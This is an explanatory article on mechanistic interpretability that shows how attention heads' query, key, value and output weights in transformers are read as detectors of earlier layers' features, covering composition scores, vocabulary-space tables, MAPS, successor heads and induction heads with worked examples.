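# Reading attention heads' query, key and value weights as detectors of what earlier layers represent

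## What query, key and value weights are, and what it means for them to detect something

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers (a vector). It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, transform the vector at each token position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, and each contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Every component's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training on many texts.

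Nobody chooses an attention head's weights by hand, so nobody knows beforehand what a given head is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out by taking trained networks apart. An attention head receives its input through three matrices of weights, the query, key and value matrices. Researchers often multiply these matrices with what earlier layers contribute, and where they find a strong match, they conclude that the head detects something those layers represent. The multiplication uses only the model's weights and no text. This argument is also used beyond small test models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, gives a special role to one family of internal directions partly because they combine with the model's weights more broadly than other directions do.

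### The residual stream

At every token position a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, the vector that the model stores for that entry in its vocabulary. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, accordingly treat the stream as a plain sum:

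x = e + o_1 + o_2 + … + o_n

Here e is the embedding and o_1 to o_n are the outputs of the layers so far. A layer "reads" from the stream only in the sense that it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

A later layer receives only x, the sum of the token embedding e and the earlier layers' outputs o_1, …, o_n, and not the separate terms. But matrix multiplication distributes over sums, so W x = W e + W o_1 + … + W o_n, and we can work out what a later matrix W does to any one earlier output without considering the rest. Reading heads from their weights depends on this property more than on any other.

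A direction in the stream may mean something, but the individual coordinates are not worth interpreting. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so the 417th coordinate means nothing in particular. A direction is a unit vector u, and the dot product u · x (multiply coordinate by coordinate, then add up) gives the amount of u in the stream. Researchers call a direction a feature when they take it to stand for one property of the input, such as "this token is a first name".

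### One head, step by step

GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a size that makes the arithmetic easy to follow, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) still uses it as the main test case. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and 64 dimensions inside each head. In each head, the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V each turn a vector of 768 numbers into one of 64, and a fourth matrix, W_O, turns 64 numbers back into 768.

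Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the computation for a position i, which may draw on itself and on every position j before it. Apart from the normalisation of the stream before each layer and the encoding of token positions, it goes like this:

1. The head multiplies the stream at position i by W_Q to get a query, q_i = W_Q x_i, and the stream at each permitted position j by W_K to get a key, k_j = W_K x_j.
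2. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension (here √64 = 8), gives a score, s_ij = q_i · k_j / 8.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one: a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im). These shares are the attention pattern.
4. The head multiplies the stream at each position j by W_V to get a value, v_j = W_V x_j, and averages the values according to the shares: r_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j.
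5. W_O turns the average into the head's output, h_i = W_O r_i, and the layer adds this to the stream at position i.

People often gloss the query as what a position is looking for, the key as what a position offers, and the value as what it hands over. The gloss is handy, but the algebra allows a simpler description in which queries and keys disappear. Write out the dot product from step 2, with T for the transpose (rows become columns):

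q_i · k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j = x_i^T W_QK x_j

All that remains is the product W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, the QK matrix, which scores how well the position doing the attending matches a position that it might attend to. Steps 4 and 5 collapse in the same manner:

h_i = W_O Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j

with W_OV = W_O W_V, the OV matrix. Nobody would run a model this way, since W_QK for one head of GPT-2 small has 589,824 entries where W_Q and W_K together have 98,304. For interpretation the products are nevertheless the better objects, because one could double W_Q and halve W_K and no score would change. They also make plain how little a head takes in. Everything has to pass through 64 dimensions, so on the key side W_QK multiplies at least 704 of the stream's 768 independent directions to zero, and it does the same on the query side.

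W_QK, together with the softmax, determines where the head reads, and W_OV determines what it moves from there and in what form the information arrives. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has attention layers but no MLPs, W_QK plays no part in the second run, and the next-token scores become a linear function of the input tokens.

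The separation between the QK and OV matrices limits what a single head can do, and Elhage and colleagues found that it causes mistakes in one-layer models. Suppose "keep" appears earlier in a text, and one head raises the probability of both "in mind" and "at bay". The QK matrix links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV matrix links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither matrix links all three words. The same head must therefore also raise the probability of "in bay" and "at mind".

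### Virtual weights and the three kinds of composition

An earlier layer uses its output weights, W_O, to produce a vector and adds it to the stream. A later layer multiplies the stream by its input weights, W_I, so the direct connection between the two layers is the product W_I W_O. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. The model's parameter file does not contain them, but every pair of layers has them, however many other layers lie between. For two heads in GPT-2 small, multiplying the later head's W_K by the earlier head's W_O gives a 64-by-64 table of how strongly each dimension of the earlier head's result feeds each dimension of the later head's key.

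*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes three ways an earlier head can feed a later one, one for each of the later head's input matrices. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output passes through the later head's query matrix and affects what the later head attends to. In K-composition, it passes through the key matrix and affects how a position matches incoming queries. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it, depend on K-composition. In V-composition, the output passes through the value matrix and changes the information the later head moves, but not its attention pattern. Two heads joined by V-composition behave like one extra head, a "virtual attention head", whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices and whose attention pattern is the product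 of the two patterns. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a single head in this way, and Elhage and colleagues credit them with the more complex attention patterns of deeper models.

To put a number on composition, Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score. Write E for the earlier head, L for the later head, and ‖ ‖ for the Frobenius norm, a measure of a matrix's overall size (square every entry, add up, take the square root). One formula then covers all three kinds, as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) sets it out:

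score = ‖M W_OV(E)‖ / (‖M‖ × ‖W_OV(E)‖)

| Kind | What the earlier head feeds | M |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | the later head's queries | W_QK(L)^T |
| K-composition | the later head's keys | W_QK(L) |
| V-composition | the later head's values | W_OV(L) |

The attending position is on the left in x_i^T W_QK x_j, so the first row has to transpose W_QK for an earlier head's output to enter on the query side.

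*Talking Heads* (2024) describes the score as how much two matrices "talk" to each other. The score ranges from 0 to 1, but two matrices can match thoroughly and still score far below 1. An identity that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive implies that two GPT-2 small heads score only 1/√64, or 0.125, if they share all 64 dimensions and weight them evenly. A score of 1 requires each matrix to have only one input direction and one output direction. The score also ignores sign, so it stays the same if the earlier head's output is reversed and repels attention where it used to attract it.

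The order of multiplication also matters. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found that their software had computed the norm with the factors in a rotated order, a shortcut that works for eigenvalues but not for this norm. The error affected one diagram. The corrected version still shows the K-composition they had emphasised, along with other links between heads that the faulty calculation had filtered out.

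### The inference

With these pieces in place, the argument for reading a head as a detector looks like this:

- Premise 1: An earlier layer writes along a direction u.
- Premise 2: A later head's query, key or value weights respond strongly to u.
- Conclusion: The head detects what u stands for, and the earlier layer represents it.

A small example shows how the premises work. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and the head has one, so W_Q and W_K are single rows and dividing by √1 in step 2 changes nothing. Let u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and suppose an earlier head writes 5u = (3, 4, 0) at first-name tokens. The later head has W_K = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and W_Q = (0, 0, 1). In the text "Mary smiled and", its query at "and" is 1.

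| Token | Stream | Key | Score from "and" | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (3, 4, 0) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 | 5 | 98.7% |
| smiled | (4, −3, 0) | 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| and | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

The vector on "smiled" has the same length as the one on "Mary", but it is perpendicular to u, so W_K maps it to zero. Without the earlier head's output on "Mary", all three keys are 0 and each token gets a third of the attention. Accordingly, the K-composition score is 1 because the earlier head writes in exactly the direction W_K reads, and the Q-composition score is 0 because W_Q maps u to zero.

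Alignment is a matter of degree, and a larger output can make up for weaker alignment. If the earlier head's output is tilted to 60 degrees from u, the key on "Mary" falls to 2.5, but that token still gets 86% of the attention. Doubling the length of the tilted output brings the key back to 5. One can compute the angle from the weights, but how much the earlier head writes on a given token also depends on the text.

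In a real model, the score between two positions is the sum of many such terms. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write it as a sum over pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it might attend to, plus terms for whatever the features leave out. In the example, only one pair contributes, (0, 0, 1) at "and" with u at "Mary". A large key is not enough by itself, because if the query at "and" had been 0, the key of 5 on "Mary" would have had no effect.

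The example makes the conclusion look safer than it is, because it supplied a label for u. Researchers can't tell from W_K alone that a direction represents first names, so they have to get its meaning from another source. Sometimes u is a token's embedding, and the token is the label. Otherwise, u may be the output of an earlier head whose function they already know, or a feature that another method extracted from the model's activity on real text. If the label is wrong, the conclusion will be wrong too, even if u closely matches the weights.

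Saying that a head "detects" u can mean three things. The weakest is that W_K u is large, which depends only on the weights. People usually mean something stronger, that on actual text the presence of u changes where the head attends or what it moves. In the everyday sense, a detector also responds to one thing and not to most others, which is a further claim about a head that has 64 dimensions to respond with. The toy head meets all three definitions because it has only one dimension and the text supplies both the name and a matching query. A real head could meet the weakest definition and fail the others.

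The second half of the conclusion, that the earlier layer represents the property, goes beyond premise 1. That premise requires the layer to write along u, but not to do so when, and only when, the property is present. Inferring what the layer represents from the weights that read its output still has some appeal, since training adjusts the layer and those weights together, and a close match between them would be strange if it served no purpose.

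### Weights and attention patterns

The phrase "attention weights" can mislead here, because many authors use it for the attention pattern, the shares a_ij in step 3. The learned matrices are fixed once training ends, while the pattern is computed anew for each text. In the example, W_K is (0.6, 0.8, 0) for any text, but the 98.7% share is specific to "Mary smiled and". The pattern also doesn't show what caused it. Elhage and colleagues note that an induction head's pattern shows which token it attends to, but that one would misunderstand an earlier head's part in this without looking at the K-composition between the two heads.

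An older dispute was about whether attention patterns explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that in recurrent networks, an earlier design, very different attention patterns often yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this does not rule out patterns as explanations. Both papers concern attention patterns, not the learned query, key and value matrices.

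Researchers hold three views about what can be concluded from a strong match in those matrices, and many draw on more than one. The first is that the weights can be interpreted directly, since analysing them can, according to Yamagiwa and colleagues, reveal global properties of a model without relying on any specific input. The second is that a match in the weights is only a hypothesis, which interventions must confirm. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls for validation by methods such as ablation, which removes a component to see what changes. The third is that the matrices must first be divided into smaller parts. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* by tracing high attention scores to features that align within a few dimensions of the space where queries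 and keys are compared.

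## The case for reading a head's function directly from its weights

Watching an attention head at work shows only what it does on the texts that somebody chose. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, point out that the same head may behave differently on other texts. Covering those could mean running the model over its whole training corpus, which outsiders often can't get. But the weights are the same for every text, and a person who understood both W_QK and W_OV would not have to guess the head's function from examples. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, add that many models are too big for most researchers to run, while multiplying out a single head's matrices takes a fraction of the computing power and memory.

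A head's function is hard to read from its weights because the directions it reads and writes have no labels. In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, we can use words to label the directions at both ends of a head's matrices.

### One-layer models as tables of words

Elhage and colleagues showed this with a device they call path expansion. A one-layer attention-only model embeds each token with a matrix W_E, lets every head add its output to the stream, and multiplies the result by an unembedding matrix W_U. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. Write t_i for the token at position i, as a long vector with a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying everything out gives

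logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j a^h_ij (W_U W^h_OV W_E) t_j

where h runs over the heads and j over the positions that i can attend to. Each term is one path from an input token to the prediction. The first path bypasses the heads and depends on the current token alone, so all it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other paths runs through a single head. The shares a^h_ij depend on the tokens as well, because the score behind them is (leaving out position and the division by √d)

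t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_E) t_j

So every head can be reduced to two tables, each with a row and a column for every token. An entry in the QK table, W_E^T W_QK W_E, measures how strongly one token attends back to another. An entry in the OV table, W_U W_OV W_E, measures how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but every entry describes a relation between two tokens and can be read without interpreting directions in the residual stream.

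One entry from each table makes what Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram, in which token A appears somewhere earlier, token B is the current token, and token C comes next. In their models, " Ralph" with a space before it is a single token, but "Ralph" without the space (after an opening quotation mark, for example) is split into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph", and their OV tables link " Ralph" to "alph", so they finish the name correctly. In another skip-trigram, "Israel" earlier and "K" now raise the logit of "nes", which continues the spelling of "Knesset", Israel's parliament.

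The best evidence for this way of reading is probably that it explains mistakes such as "keep in bay". Anyone who has the two tables can list the wrong pairings without running the model. Elhage and colleagues often found such pairings in the weights, although they did not measure how much the mistakes worsened the model's predictions.

Single entries can mislead, though. An entry may be close to zero only because another head has the same effect. QK entries for different attending tokens are not on a common scale, since softmax is applied separately to each query's scores. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, or a large database that one knows how to query. They see no algorithmic mystery left, but the tables contain too much for anyone to hold in mind.

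### A test for copying

Elhage and colleagues saw copying more often than any other behavior in the tables, so they looked for a number that would measure it. Their test uses eigenvalues. Let M be a head's OV table and v a weighted set of tokens. If M v = λ v, then v is an eigenvector of M and λ is its eigenvalue. When λ is positive, attending to the tokens in v raises the logits of those same tokens in the same proportions. The set might be as broad as all plural words or as narrow as the different capitalisations of one word. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many that are complex numbers, whereas a copying head's table should have mostly positive ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copy to a significant degree, which agrees with what they saw when they inspected the tables.

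They warn, however, that positive eigenvalues are not proof of copying. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to see why:

| | Attending to A | Attending to B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in A's logit | −1 | −2 |
| Change in B's logit | +3 | +4 |

This table's eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, but attending to A still makes A less likely. The eigenvalues of any square matrix have the same sum as its diagonal entries, which here are −1 and 4. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee copying on average over the vocabulary, but not for any particular token. Elhage and colleagues also considered the diagonal itself, and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. They found that these measures agreed, but did not think any of them fully defined copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words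 rather than the words themselves.

### Translating deeper models into the vocabulary

In a deeper model, a head's matrices no longer link words directly to words. By the middle layers, many heads and MLPs have added to the embedding, and path expansion can't multiply through the MLPs because they aren't linear.

Dar and colleagues proposed translating the stream back into words at every layer. They start from an identity. Let R be a matrix that undoes the embedding, so that W_E R is the identity matrix, and let x̂ = W_E^T x be the stream scored against every token in the vocabulary. Then

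x_i^T W_QK x_j = x̂_i^T (R W_QK R^T) x̂_j

and the matrix in the middle is a token-by-token table again. This equation holds for any stream and any weights, random ones included, so it isn't evidence of anything by itself. The claim that needs support is that x̂ sensibly describes what the stream holds halfway through the model. In practice Dar and colleagues don't keep the identity exact either. A human reader only looks at the highest entries, and with a standard inverse (the pseudo-inverse) those represent the full vector badly, so they use W_E^T in place of R. That brings back the one-layer table W_E^T W_QK W_E, now for heads at any depth.

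They say explicitly that this treats weights as detectors. They describe the residual stream as a sum of vectors that each represent a concept, and a column of an MLP's input weights as responding when its concept is present in the sum. They identify that concept by checking which token embeddings the column responds to most. They extend the argument to the attention matrices.

Their evidence for heads is weaker than their argument. They picked a few of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads by hand, printed the top 50 word pairs for each, and recognised patterns involving word parts, gender, geography and parts of speech. We can't estimate from hand-picked examples how common readable heads are. They also ran a broader check on 60 film reviews. For each stream vector, they took the weight vectors most active in that layer and measured how many of the stream vector's top 100 words were also among the top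 words of those weights. They compared this overlap with the overlap for randomly drawn stream vectors, and concluded that the weights mirror the stream "at least to some extent". For attention, this check covered the value and output weights but not the query and key weights.

A table of word pairs also mixes together everything a head does. Singular value decomposition (SVD) separates it, by writing the matrix as a sum of ranked pairs of directions:

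W_OV = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + …

For each pair, the head measures the amount of v_k in the stream, multiplies it by the strength σ_k, and writes the result along u_k. A head of GPT-2 has at most 64 such pairs, and multiplying u_k by W_U turns it into a list of words. Millidge and Black (2022) read heads and MLPs from such lists and had a language model describe them. In late layers of GPT-2 medium, many lists have an obvious theme, while lists from random matrices have none. One head in layer 22, for example, has separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Lists from early layers are mostly unreadable, and the method has had little success with QK matrices. Elhelo and Geva object that the method doesn't connect inputs to outputs, so we can't tell from a list about newspapers which tokens make the head write about them.

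There is also no obvious reason for singular vectors to match a model's features. SVD forces its directions to be perpendicular, whether or not the features are. And if two strengths are equal, rotating the two pairs together gives another valid decomposition, so near-ties make the individual lists unreliable. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) finds that singular vectors do line up with features in a toy model that includes an attention head and has directly observable features. It then proves that they must do so under certain conditions, and confirms the resulting predictions in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models. Several features can align at once only if they are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the result doesn't justify reading every singular vector of every head as a feature.

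### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, changed what goes in at the input end. They passed each token's embedding through the model's first MLP before giving it to the head, so their table is

W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E)

This still requires no text, since the MLP processes each token separately. Gould and colleagues looked for heads that map an item in a sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "1" to "2". They built a test set from eight such sequences, including the numbers up to 200, the days, the months and the letters. A head passes the test for "Monday" if the table gives "Tuesday" a higher score than any other day, and it counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the test tokens. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 (an open model family from Meta), in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

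To find out what a later head's weights respond to in an early layer's output, Gould and colleagues took the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B and analysed the first MLP's outputs with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions. The most important direction for "13" was usually the same as for "3", "23" and "93". On average, 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit shared their group's most common direction. When they multiplied the resulting ten "mod-10" directions by W_U W_OV, each one mainly raised the logits of numbers whose last digit was one higher.

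The directions could have been an artefact of the autoencoder, so the researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read a numeral's last digit from the MLP's output. The probe's ten directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the autoencoder's, where 1 would mean identical. Although the probe was trained only on numerals, it also gave the right place in the sequence (mod 10) for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and number words.

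Gould and colleagues also edited the input by taking the MLP's output for "fifth", subtracting the direction for 5 and adding the one for 7. The head then favoured "eighth", as it would for "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Edits to a smaller digit worked much worse. The head generally favours larger numbers over smaller ones, and the ten directions don't capture this preference. The edits also failed to steer days or letters. The mod-10 directions are therefore only part of what the head's value weights respond to.

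On ordinary text, the head also had other functions. Gould and colleagues removed its direct contribution to the prediction on 128 passages from The Pile, a large text collection. Where this made the prediction worse, succession accounted for the largest share of the damage, about 38%. The head also helped complete acronyms, such as "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (". They had not seen this in the successor table because they had only looked up successors in it.

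### MAPS

Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, widens the search to many relations at once. It builds the OV table W_U W_OV W_E for every head in a model and compares it with lists of word pairs, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo) for the relation between a country and its capital. A head's score for a relation R is

φ_R = share of pairs (s, t) in which t is among the k highest outputs for s

For most relations k is 10, or 25 in the Llama-3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation when it scores 15% or more, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. With k at 10 and a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, a random ranking would score about 0.02%, so the threshold is far above chance even though a head can miss most capitals and still qualify. They tested 20 relations, covering facts, grammar, translation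 and simple operations on words, in six models from GPT-2 xl to Llama-3.1 70B.

To test whether the scores describe what heads do, they fed the models short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head's output promoted "London". In Llama-3.1 8B, when they made each head attend only to the word in question, the weight-based and output-based scores had a correlation between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. With normal attention the correlation usually stayed high, though for a word's last letter it fell from 0.67 to 0.36. For two factual relations, linking products to companies and works to locations, it was below 0.5 in both settings. Most of their word lists contain only single tokens, but in three other models the correlation was about as high for names longer than one token in 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation.

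They also tested Pythia 12B on tasks that need a particular relation, after removing either the heads with the highest scores for that relation or the same number of random heads. The table gives the model's accuracy, and the last column shows how removing the high-scoring heads affected tasks that need other relations.

| Relation | Intact model | High-scoring heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after |
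|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89%, 89% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91%, 74% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, 88% |

This is the strongest validation any of these methods has. A ranking computed without any text identified heads whose removal hurts performance on one kind of task and, in the case of capitals, hardly affects others. The drops in the Llama-3.1 models were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 relations they exceeded those in the comparisons. Because Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads at a time in Pythia 12B, the experiment supports the ranking as a whole more than the label on each head. MAPS also recovered the heads that earlier studies of GPT-2 small and medium had identified as copying names or supplying capitals.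 It found 25 more heads with similar tables in the small model and 46 more in the medium one, but it is an open question whether the models use all of them for such tasks.

MAPS can also start from a head instead of a relation. It selects the 30 tokens whose embeddings W_OV shrinks least or stretches most, lists the top five outputs for each, and has GPT-4o look for a pattern. GPT-4o found one in 62% of the 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. In 80% of the cases they reviewed, human judges agreed with it on whether a pattern was present. The selection method strongly affects which entries are examined. Dar and colleagues had taken the highest-scoring pairs, which favours tokens with long embeddings. In GPT-2 xl, the two selections overlap by only 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, although both come from the same matrix.

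### Do middle layers use the embedding's directions?

Interpreting deep models through their vocabulary assumes that a direction that represents a word in the embedding or unembedding also represents it in the middle layers. The architecture doesn't require this, because an early layer could write along directions that correspond to no word, and later layers could learn to read them.

Dar and colleagues found evidence that the assumption holds to some degree at every depth. They took two copies of BERT, an older language model from Google, trained from different random starting weights. When they compared the weights directly, the layers matched at random. After they translated the weights into the vocabulary, each layer tended to match the same layer in the other copy. The translation should not have helped if the middle layers had no stable relation to the vocabulary.

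Dar and colleagues had less success with a more demanding test. They used the vocabulary to translate the residual stream of GPT-2 medium into that of a smaller GPT-2, whose last layers they had trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Only 3 of 11 attempts did clearly better than the 50% accuracy expected by chance. Those three reached about 70% with the stream from the larger model's top layers.

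The results for MAPS also vary by layer. GPT-4o found patterns in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but in only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Elhelo and Geva suspect that early layers compute general-purpose features for later layers to use, which no pair of words can express. They also expect MAPS to miss idioms and anything to do with position. A head with an unreadable table may therefore have a definite function. Gould and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using the first MLP's output in place of the raw embedding, but this covers only what a single early layer does to a single token.

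Work from 2025 and 2026 improves the readings but leaves questions open. Yamagiwa and colleagues address the bias towards long embeddings by subtracting the average unembedding vector from each token's vector, scaling the result to length 1, and measuring how much of it lies within the 64 dimensions that a head reads or writes. This still describes heads in terms of words. Of the 20 strongest links they found from one head's output to another's value weights in GPT-2 small, only one joined two heads of known function, and they found the rest hard to interpret. *Beyond Components* divides heads along their singular directions and finds several overlapping subfunctions in heads that had seemed to have a single function, though some directions remain hard to interpret. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies a similar decomposition to MLP weights, again without training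 any extra model.

The evidence is also mostly about what a head moves once it attends somewhere, since MAPS, successor heads and the most readable SVD lists all concern the OV matrix. There is little vocabulary-based evidence about where a head attends in a deep model beyond Dar and colleagues' hand-picked QK tables, and Elhelo and Geva name the missing QK matrix as a limitation of MAPS. Tables of single tokens can't easily fill this gap, because Q- and K-composition can bring in information from other positions.

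## Induction heads: key weights that look for the previous token

Induction heads are the best-known case in which researchers have worked out from a model's weights where a head attends, even though that depends on information from another position. An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, the head attends from the second "Mrs" to "Dursley" and raises the logit of "Dursley". Elhage and colleagues found such heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, and traced the behavior to a match between the heads' key weights and the output of a head in the first layer. This is the strongest case for reading weights directly, because the matrices suggest a complete algorithm and researchers can test its further predictions.

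### How two heads continue a pattern

One head can't do this by itself. A query for "Mrs" would match the earlier "Mrs", but the token to copy is the one after it. Two heads in different layers solve the problem by building each position's key from the token before it:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before, and copies the token there into the stream. The stream at "Dursley" then also contains "Mrs".
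2. The induction head's query weights read the current token, while its key weights read the copy of the preceding token. The query from the second "Mrs" therefore matches the key at "Dursley".
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies the token it attends to, so "Dursley" becomes more likely to come next.

If the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads in this model attend to a special token at the start of the text and have little effect. The algorithm works for any pair of tokens, whereas the skip-trigrams of a one-layer model only cover tokens that the model has learned to associate.

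A previous-token head has to select by position and ignore content. Elhage and colleagues explain how its weights can do this if the model encodes positions as waves. In the simplest version, position j has the vector p_j = (cos θj, sin θj), a point on a circle, and moving one position ahead rotates the point by θ. If the head's QK matrix contains this rotation, R, the score between positions i and j is

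p_i^T R p_j = cos(θ(i − j − 1))

which is highest when j = i − 1, the position just before.

We can now write out what the induction head compares. Call the previous-token head E and the induction head L, and let e_j be the embedding of the token at position j. If E attends only to the preceding token, the stream at j is x_j = e_j + W_OV(E) e_{j−1}. The score x_i^T W_QK x_j, where W_QK belongs to L, then splits into four terms:

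| Composition | Term | What the head compares |
|---|---|---|
| None | e_i^T W_QK e_j | The current token and the token at j |
| K | e_i^T W_QK W_OV(E) e_{j−1} | The current token and the token before j |
| Q | (W_OV(E) e_{i−1})^T W_QK e_j | The token before the current one and the token at j |
| Q and K | (W_OV(E) e_{i−1})^T W_QK W_OV(E) e_{j−1} | The tokens before both positions |

An induction head of the simplest kind depends on the K-composition term. Writing embeddings as W_E t turns that term into a token-by-token table:

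W_E^T W_QK W_OV(E) W_E

The entry for tokens s and t measures how strongly s attends to a position right after t. For an induction head, the diagonal entries, where s and t are the same token, should be large and positive. The entries form a readable table of where a second-layer head attends, which one can compute without any text. More elaborate induction heads use additional terms. In some two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found a first-layer head that attends a little further back, presumably so that later heads can match more than one preceding token.

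### A worked example

In a small example, the vocabulary has two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the residual stream has four dimensions. Dimensions 1 and 2 hold the current token, and the earlier head copies the previous token into dimensions 3 and 4. The induction head's W_Q and W_V read dimensions 1 and 2, its W_K reads dimensions 3 and 4, and its W_O writes to dimensions 1 and 2. On the text "A B A", the query at the last position is (1, 0), the vector for A.

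| Position | Token | Stream | Key | Score from the last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | B | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | A | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The first A has nothing before it, so its key is zero. B follows an A, so it has the highest score and the head copies it. If W_K had read dimensions 1 and 2 instead, the scores would have been 1, 0 and 1, and the head would have attended to the two As.

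Without the division by √2, softmax turns scores of 0, 1 and 0 into shares of 21%, 58% and 21%. Multiplying W_Q by ten would raise B's share above 99.9%. The last position still holds A in dimensions 1 and 2, so W_O has to write B more strongly than A is held there for the model to predict B.

The induction head's W_QK and the earlier head's OV matrix each have two entries of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each has a norm of √2. Their product also has two entries of 1, so the K-composition score is √2 / (√2 × √2), or 0.71. The score is below 1 despite the perfect match because the heads share two dimensions. The Q- and V-composition scores are 0 because W_Q and W_V don't read from the dimensions the earlier head writes to. Multiplying W_Q or W_O by a constant leaves all three scores unchanged.

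### The evidence from 2021

Elhage and colleagues computed composition scores for every pair of heads across the two layers, then subtracted the score expected from random matrices of the same shape. Most heads had no substantial composition, but a few second-layer heads stood out for their K-composition with a single first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token and less to the current token and the one two back. In the figure they corrected for the software error, two of the second-layer heads also compose with another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

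Elhage and colleagues used the scores to choose which heads to examine, then learned what those heads do by observing their attention patterns. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the selected heads often attended to earlier occurrences of the token that came next. The researchers acknowledge that one famous paragraph can't establish how a head behaves in general, so they also used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Patterns learned from ordinary text don't help a model predict which random token follows another, but the heads still attended to the right positions. This is good evidence that they follow a general rule, but it doesn't show that K-composition implements it, since a different mechanism could produce the same attention pattern.

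If induction heads work as proposed, the K-composition term should match each token with itself, and the OV matrix should copy tokens. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" checked both predictions by applying an eigenvalue test for copying to the weights. Every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues on both measures.

They also considered whether this check was circular, since they had selected the heads for their high K-composition and were now examining the K-composition term. Their reply is that a high score doesn't imply positive eigenvalues. The worked example shows why. We can change W_K in ways that keep the score at 0.71 but ruin the algorithm:

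| Key weights | K-composition score | Eigenvalues of the K-composition term | Scores on "A B A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.71 | 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| With the sign reversed | 0.71 | −1, −1 | 0, −1, 0 |
| With dimensions 3 and 4 swapped | 0.71 | 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1 |

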